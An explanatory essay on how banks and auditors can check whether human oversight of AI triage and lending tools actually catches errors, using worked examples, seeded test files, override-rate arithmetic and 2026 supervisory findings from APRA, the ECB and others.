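Banks can use AI to decide which alerts a person should read, and in what order. An AI agent might collect the customer's history, compare the payment with earlier ones and recommend closing the alert or investigating further. The cases of Commonwealth Bank, TD and Citigroup suggest where this could go wrong, but they cannot show how well AI does the work, because those banks relied on fixed rules and limits.

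In the earlier example, suppose an AI system closes 6,000 of the 10,000 monthly alerts, including 10 of the 500 that deserve a report. Fifteen analysts could read the other 4,000, and the remaining ten could clear the backlog of 36,000 in about 13 months. Even with the system's mistakes, the bank would find 490 reportable cases a month instead of 350.

But the head of the department could instead cut those ten jobs, saving $900,000 a year at $90,000 each. The old alerts would then stay unread, and nobody would have time to check the system's decisions. The department head could save more money by letting the system close more alerts, so someone else should decide how many it may close. The bank could also require savings from triage to stay in the monitoring budget until the backlog is gone.

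Checking a random sample of closed alerts is necessary, but it is slow to detect small failures. If analysts reread 300 of the 6,000 each month, they will find about one mistake every two months. If the system got much worse and wrongly closed 100 reportable alerts a month, they would find about five a month, enough to detect the failure fairly quickly.

A faster test is to mix in 200 old alerts that led to reports, leaving out any that the developers used to build the system. A system that misses 2% would wrongly close about four of them, and one that misses 20% would close about 40. This test is also limited, because it includes only the kinds of crime that analysts have already recognised.

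The bank's records show which alerts analysts reported, not which customers were criminals, so a system trained on them may also learn the analysts' mistakes. If overworked analysts closed alerts too quickly, the system will do the same. At TD, the lack of further branch reports on a customer could mean that the suspicious deposits had stopped, or that the bank had told its staff to stop reporting them.

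A wrong recommendation can also mislead the analysts who read the remaining alerts, as it did the fact-checkers that Jain and colleagues studied. A bank could test for this by showing half of its analysts the recommendation only after they have recorded their own view.

Triage systems sort only the alerts that monitoring software raises, so a bank with TD's gaps could install an excellent triage system and still leave 92% of its transactions unchecked. Closing such gaps requires new monitoring rules, which produce new alerts that someone has to read. Reading them would be a good use of the time that triage saves.

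## Auditing whether the whole arrangement works

Each part of a bank's arrangement for catching errors can pass its own check while the whole fails. Validators may confirm that the scorecard works with accurate inputs, and pay reviewers may confirm that volume bonuses have ended. Credit officers may still approve applications with inflated incomes because they have two minutes per file. To audit the whole arrangement, auditors follow cases from the application form to the outcome and look for the point where errors get through.

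*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a policy or a training certificate is weak evidence that oversight works. The paper also offers a template for recording who monitors a tool, what information they see and what authority they have to step in. When the team applied it to a hiring tool, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. An auditor can fill in the template and then test whether the people named in it do what it describes.

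The test has five steps:

1. Collect a sample of decisions, with the tool's recommendations, the overrides and the outcomes.
2. Insert test cases that contain known errors.
3. Interview reviewers and risk staff separately.
4. Trace several objections to see what each one changed.
5. Compare people's pay with the risk outcomes of their work.

At the invented bank, the audit might take about 600 hours, or four months for one person. The auditors should not report to the lending business or have helped design the arrangement.

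### Why the override rate misleads

Auditors need to know what the right decision was in each case. Repayment is a poor guide, since a sound borrower can fall ill and default, and rejected applicants have no loan to repay. A better method is to have an experienced officer from another team decide a sample of files again, with an hour for each and without seeing the score or the first decision.

Many firms could produce an override rate much more cheaply, but it does not show whether reviewers help. Suppose a tool gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. Reviewers override 50 recommendations, of which 20 were errors and 30 were correct:

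Final errors = 100 − 20 + 30 = 110

The reviewers appear active, but the bank would have made fewer errors without them. The table compares them with other invented teams.

| Team | Overrides | Errors corrected | Correct recommendations spoiled | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The team in the example | 50 | 20 | 30 | 110 |
| A team that overrides at random | 50 | 5 | 45 | 140 |
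| A skilled team | 50 | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| A skilled team that rarely overrides | 10 | 9 | 1 | 92 |

The team in the example has some skill, since it overrode 20% of the tool's wrong recommendations and only 3.3% of the correct ones. It still added more errors than it corrected, because the tool made nine correct recommendations for every wrong one. Auditors should therefore report both percentages. Gaube and colleagues similarly treat monitoring as a task of telling signs of a real problem from everything else a reviewer sees.

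Some errors also cost more than others. In the earlier lending example, a default costs the bank $5,000 and rejecting a good borrower costs it $400. If the 20 corrected errors were bad loans and the 30 new ones are wrongly rejected borrowers, the overrides save $100,000 and cost $12,000. If it is the other way round, they save $8,000 and cost $150,000. In the first case, the overrides are profitable even though they add more errors than they correct, but 30 people were wrongly refused a loan, and the auditors should report that too.

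Small samples can mislead as well. If 20 of 50 overrides were correct, the true success rate could plausibly be from 27% to 54%, so the team might be doing more good than harm. Checking 200 overrides would narrow the range to about 33% to 47%. The auditors should also check about 200 cases in which reviewers followed the tool. In the example, that sample would contain about 17 errors that the reviewers let through.

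### Test cases with known errors

Real files take a long time to check and some errors are rare, so auditors can add invented applications with known faults to the officers' queue. Some might overstate an income or leave out a debt. Others should be good applications that the tool wrongly rejects, because officers who look only for bad loans will miss those.

The invented lender sends 100 files a day to its officers. Over three months, 100 test files would make up less than 2% of their work. Another 20 should go into the automatic process to test the referral rules. For example, an application with a false income and a score of 690 should reach an officer but may not. Someone outside the lending business has to keep the list of test files and make sure the bank doesn't pay out money on them or send false records to a credit bureau.

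The same files can show why officers miss errors. Suppose that on randomly chosen days the bank suspends its target for the number of files closed, and that officers catch 35 of 50 test errors on those days but only 20 of 50 on ordinary days. A gap that large would hardly ever occur by chance if the days were otherwise alike. The bank would learn that its officers can find many of these errors and that the target stops them from doing so. More training would not solve that problem, though it might help with the 15 errors that officers missed even without the target.

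Officers should know that the bank uses test files, since secret tests would damage trust once someone discovered them. Telling officers probably makes the results slightly too good, because people take more care when they expect a test. The results are also too uncertain to use against individuals, because an officer who normally catches 80% of errors will catch six or fewer out of ten about one time in eight.

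A perfect result can also reassure a bank too much. If officers catch all 20 test files with a missing debt, they could still overlook up to 14% of such errors. Test files contain only faults the auditors thought of, so they cannot replace the sample of real decisions.

### Interviews, objections and pay

Auditors should interview credit officers, team managers, model validators and risk officers separately, and ask them the same questions. Asking about the last time someone disagreed with a score, and what happened next, is better than asking for opinions of the bank's culture. A manager may say that officers can take as long as they need, while most officers say they get a phone call whenever they close fewer than 20 files in a day. The system's records of time per file can help settle which account is right.

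Senior executives at Commonwealth Bank were much more confident than middle managers that it was safe to report a problem, so interviewing only executives would have given too favourable a picture. Laker and colleagues also read committee papers and internal audit reports, and met regulators and the financial ombudsman scheme, so they could compare what people at the bank told them with other evidence. An auditor needs similar checks because people often misjudge their own behaviour, as participants in the European Commission's experiment did.

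Auditors can also use the interviews to find objections to trace. They might choose four from the official register, four from the reasons officers gave for overrides and four that came up only in interviews. The last four may be missing from the register because staff don't trust it or don't know how to use it. To avoid judging with hindsight, the auditors should choose the objections before learning how each one ended.

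For each objection, they record who received it, what evidence that person considered, what changed and how long it took. At the invented bank, the trail might look like this:

- In March, three officers tell their manager that one broker's customers all seem to earn $95,000.
- In April, the manager passes this to the modelling team.
- In May, the modelling team replies that the scorecard is working and that brokers are someone else's job.
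- In June, someone marks the issue as closed, and the broker is still sending applications.

Everyone in this example did something, but nobody had the job of investigating the broker. Neither an override rate nor a validation report would have revealed that.

The arrangement may be working even when an objection changes nothing, because the person who rejected it may have weighed the evidence and given good reasons. If every objection in the register was accepted, the auditors should ask whether staff raise only the ones they expect to succeed.

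An issue can be marked closed without being fixed. Commonwealth Bank required its risk staff to review the closure of serious issues, but its policy did not specify how to verify that the problem had been fixed. Auditors should repeat the test that first exposed the problem.

In the last step, the auditors examine payroll records, because a pay policy describes only what a bank could do. Suppose the half of the officers who caught the most errors received an average bonus of $4,000, and the other half $7,000. The bank is paying more to the officers who catch fewer errors. The auditors can also check what happened to the pay and promotion of validators who rejected models and risk officers who opposed a launch. These groups are usually too small for statistics, so the auditors have to read the reasons given in each person's review. They should also check whether the board cut executives' bonuses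 before a problem became public or only afterward.

### Totals that hide failures

Boards usually see the results of an audit as a few totals. Suppose a bank has 1,000 important controls, the checks and restrictions meant to keep its risks down. Of the 100 that apply to its lending tools, 30 do not work properly, and of the other 900, 45 do not. The overall failure rate is 7.5%, which is below a 10% threshold even though the rate for lending tools is 30%.

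Commonwealth Bank's own ratings at the end of December 2017 show how much a total can leave out. They cover key controls for risks that the bank considered high or very high before taking any controls into account. An executive committee paper from February 2018 gave these shares of controls rated marginal or unsatisfactory:

| Risk area | Share rated weak | Compared with the bank's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
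| Whole group | 11.7% | Above the 10% trigger for concern |
| Security | Over 20% | Above the 20% limit |
| Resilience | Over 20% | Above the 20% limit |
| Data | 15.4% | Above the 15% trigger for concern |
| Conduct | 11.7% | Above 10% |
| Disclosure, errors and financial crime | 4% to 9% | Below 10% |

The total was less than two percentage points above a trigger, so it gave only a mild warning, even though two areas had exceeded their limits. The three worst areas would have mattered most to anyone auditing algorithmic tools, because such tools depend heavily on sound data and secure, reliable systems.

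The low figure for financial crime is also doubtful, because AUSTRAC had sued the bank over its money-laundering controls only four months earlier. The bank may have fixed some of those controls by December. But a percentage also gives every control the same weight, so the missing transaction code that caused the late cash reports might have counted as a single weak control.

Laker and colleagues warned that even the bank's improved measures could produce an acceptable total when an individual control was unsatisfactory. They preferred narrower measures, such as the number of days it took to deal with a money-laundering alert, which the bank had begun reporting to a board committee.

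Average customer satisfaction scores have the same weakness. If 990 customers rate a lender nine out of ten and ten wrongly rejected applicants rate it zero, the average is still 8.9. Commonwealth Bank's board received figures on overall satisfaction but not on complaints, so it learned little about the customers with the worst experiences.

Too much detail can also hide a problem. According to a June 2017 paper for the bank's board risk committee, staff had reported many known technology issues separately, at different times, and nobody had an overall view. A useful report for directors therefore gives the total, the worst areas and any single failure that could do serious harm.

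### What supervisors found in 2026

In late 2025 APRA examined the use of AI at a group of large Australian banks, insurers and pension trustees. In an April letter to all the firms it supervises, APRA (2026) reported that every firm in the group was adopting AI, and that many were testing or introducing it for tasks such as processing loan applications and sorting insurance claims.

Many boards were still developing the technical knowledge they needed to challenge management. APRA found that they relied too much on presentations and summaries from vendors, without examining risks such as unpredictable behaviour. A vendor chooses the examples in its presentation, so directors would learn more from the bank's test files, especially the ones that both the tool and the officers got wrong.

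APRA also criticised firms for testing AI at a single point in time and by sample, even though models can change and get worse. Few firms monitored their tools continuously. If a bank audits an AI agent every February and the supplier replaces the underlying model in March, the results may be out of date for 11 months. The same criticism applies to the audit described above if a bank does it only once. A bank could instead run 20 test files a month, which takes no more files than running 240 once a year. If officers' success at catching errors fell from 80% to 40%, the bank would see the number caught drop from about 16 to about eight within a month.

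Many risk and internal audit teams lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, particularly agents, automated decisions and code written with AI. As a result, they often checked a tool only after the firm had started using it. Test files can partly make up for the missing skills, because an auditor who knows the right answer to a case can check the agent's answer without knowing how the agent reached it. Finding the cause of a wrong answer still takes someone who can follow the agent's actions.

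The letter is limited as evidence because APRA wrote of "many" boards and "few" firms without giving numbers, and it named no firm. APRA expects human involvement in high-risk decisions, but the letter does not discuss the pay or targets of the people involved, or how much time they have, so a firm could meet that expectation on paper with an officer who has one minute per file.

APRA warned that it would take stronger supervisory action, and enforcement where appropriate, against firms that fail to control AI risks, but said it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage" (RegTech Analyst, 2026, *APRA calls for better AI risk management in finance*). Its plans became more specific in August, when it said it would require reviews of AI governance (Cueto, 2026, *APRA sharpens insurer scrutiny on AI, cyber and climate risk*). By November, APRA's John Lonsdale said that two of its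 three concerns about AI had escalated, so the warning alone had evidently not been enough (Wood, 2026, *Regulator says AI threat has worsened and governance still lags*).

ASIC also plans to review how banks use AI and how this affects customers, according to iTnews' *ASIC to review banking sector AI use and customer impacts*. The review could provide evidence on outcomes, which APRA's letter lacks.

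European supervisors described similar weaknesses. Pedro Machado, a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, said in a February speech that many banks considered themselves well equipped to manage AI, but he called for clearer accountability, better oversight by senior managers and stronger challenge from risk, compliance and audit staff (Machado, 2026, *Technology is neutral, governance is not*). Supervisors kept finding banks that split responsibility among technology teams, data scientists, business units and control staff without making clear who answered for the result, which is how the complaint about the broker got lost at the invented bank.

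Supervisors disagree more about what to do. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. The two are compatible, and the experiments on human reviewers give good reason to doubt that a person in the loop is enough. But an accountable executive also needs evidence of how many errors get through, because otherwise they will be held to account only after a scandal.

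Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman* in July that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favoured lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI. That would leave supervisors more time for tools that can do serious harm. It would also give anyone who wants to launch a tool quickly a reason to label it "low-risk". Even a program that only summarises tax returns can lead to a wrong lending decision if a summary is wrong. An auditor should therefore check a sample of the tools a bank has labelled low-risk.

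Other supervisors have concentrated on finding out what firms do. South Africa's Prudential Authority carried out its first national survey of AI in the financial sector and increased its scrutiny of technology risks (Malinga, *Banks face stricter AI scrutiny as regulator sharpens focus*, 2026). New Zealand's central bank reviewed general risk management at nine deposit takers and found that all nine needed improvements in areas such as the independence of the staff who check controls (RegAlert, *RBNZ Risk Management Thematic Report*, 2026). That review was not about AI, but a bank whose checkers lack independence will have the same problem when they check an AI agent.

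### Whether reform lasts

Commonwealth Bank's reforms have an unusually long record. After the 2018 inquiry, the bank made a legally enforceable promise to APRA that required a remedial plan and an independent reviewer. The reviewer, an IBM-owned consultancy called Promontory, reported to APRA every quarter.

Promontory's *Independent Review of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia's Remedial Action Plan* (September 2021) concluded that the bank had completed the plan and was in many ways "almost unrecognisable". Business units had taken over responsibility for non-financial risk from the second line. The bank had also given the operational risk and compliance functions more staff and higher status, and made it easier to cut pay after poor risk outcomes. But Promontory wrote that the bank had achieved some results with distinction while "others just passed", and that the "long game" of sustaining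 them was still to come.

The bank later hired Promontory again to assess whether the changes had lasted. Promontory's *RAP Sustainability Review* (January 2026) found that the changes had lasted in all 15 areas it examined and that the bank had continued to improve. It found no evidence of the complacency and insularity that the 2018 panel had described. But it warned that financial success could again weaken attention to non-financial risk, and that the board had to keep challenging management.

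The review is reasonable evidence that the new committees and procedures still exist and that senior staff take them seriously. Promontory's consultants knew the bank well and watched several of its risk committees at work. But the bank commissioned the review, supplied the information and checked a draft for factual errors. Promontory had also earlier declared the reforms complete, so reporting that they had seriously failed to last might have cast doubt on its own work. These concerns don't show that its conclusion is wrong.

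The review's larger gap is that its published summary gives no figures on customers' outcomes or on how many errors the bank's staff catch. Promontory wrote, as it had in 2021, that customers' outcomes would ultimately determine whether the reforms had succeeded.

Independent confirmation would have to come from someone who had not approved the reforms before, such as APRA's own staff or a firm that APRA selects. That reviewer should choose its own samples from the bank's records and publish the results even if they are unfavourable. The 2018 inquiry left several figures that a reviewer could measure again:

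| Measure | Earlier figure | How an outsider could check it now |
|---|---|---|
| Weak key controls for high risks | 11.7% in December 2017 | Test a sample of controls instead of relying on the bank's ratings |
| Time to resolve a serious issue | 275 days in mid-2017 | Count from the day someone first raised the issue |
| Audit issues that business units closed with some of the risk remaining | 12% in the first half of 2016 | Repeat the original tests on a random sample of closed issues |
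| Staff rated "partially met" on risk who lost no bonus | 27% in 2016/17 | Compare ratings with payroll records at each level of seniority |
| Middle managers confident of protection if they report a problem | 68% in the panel's survey | Ask the same question in an anonymous survey that the bank does not run |

A bank could improve one of these figures by making another worse. For instance, if managers close issues too early, the average time falls but the share of closed issues with some risk remaining rises. The reviewer should therefore look at the figures together.

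It would also help to know who first discovered each serious problem. In 2015 AUSTRAC noticed the missing cash reports before the bank did. If staff now find most serious problems before regulators, journalists or customers do, and the bank fixes them, that would be much better evidence of lasting reform than another review of its procedures.
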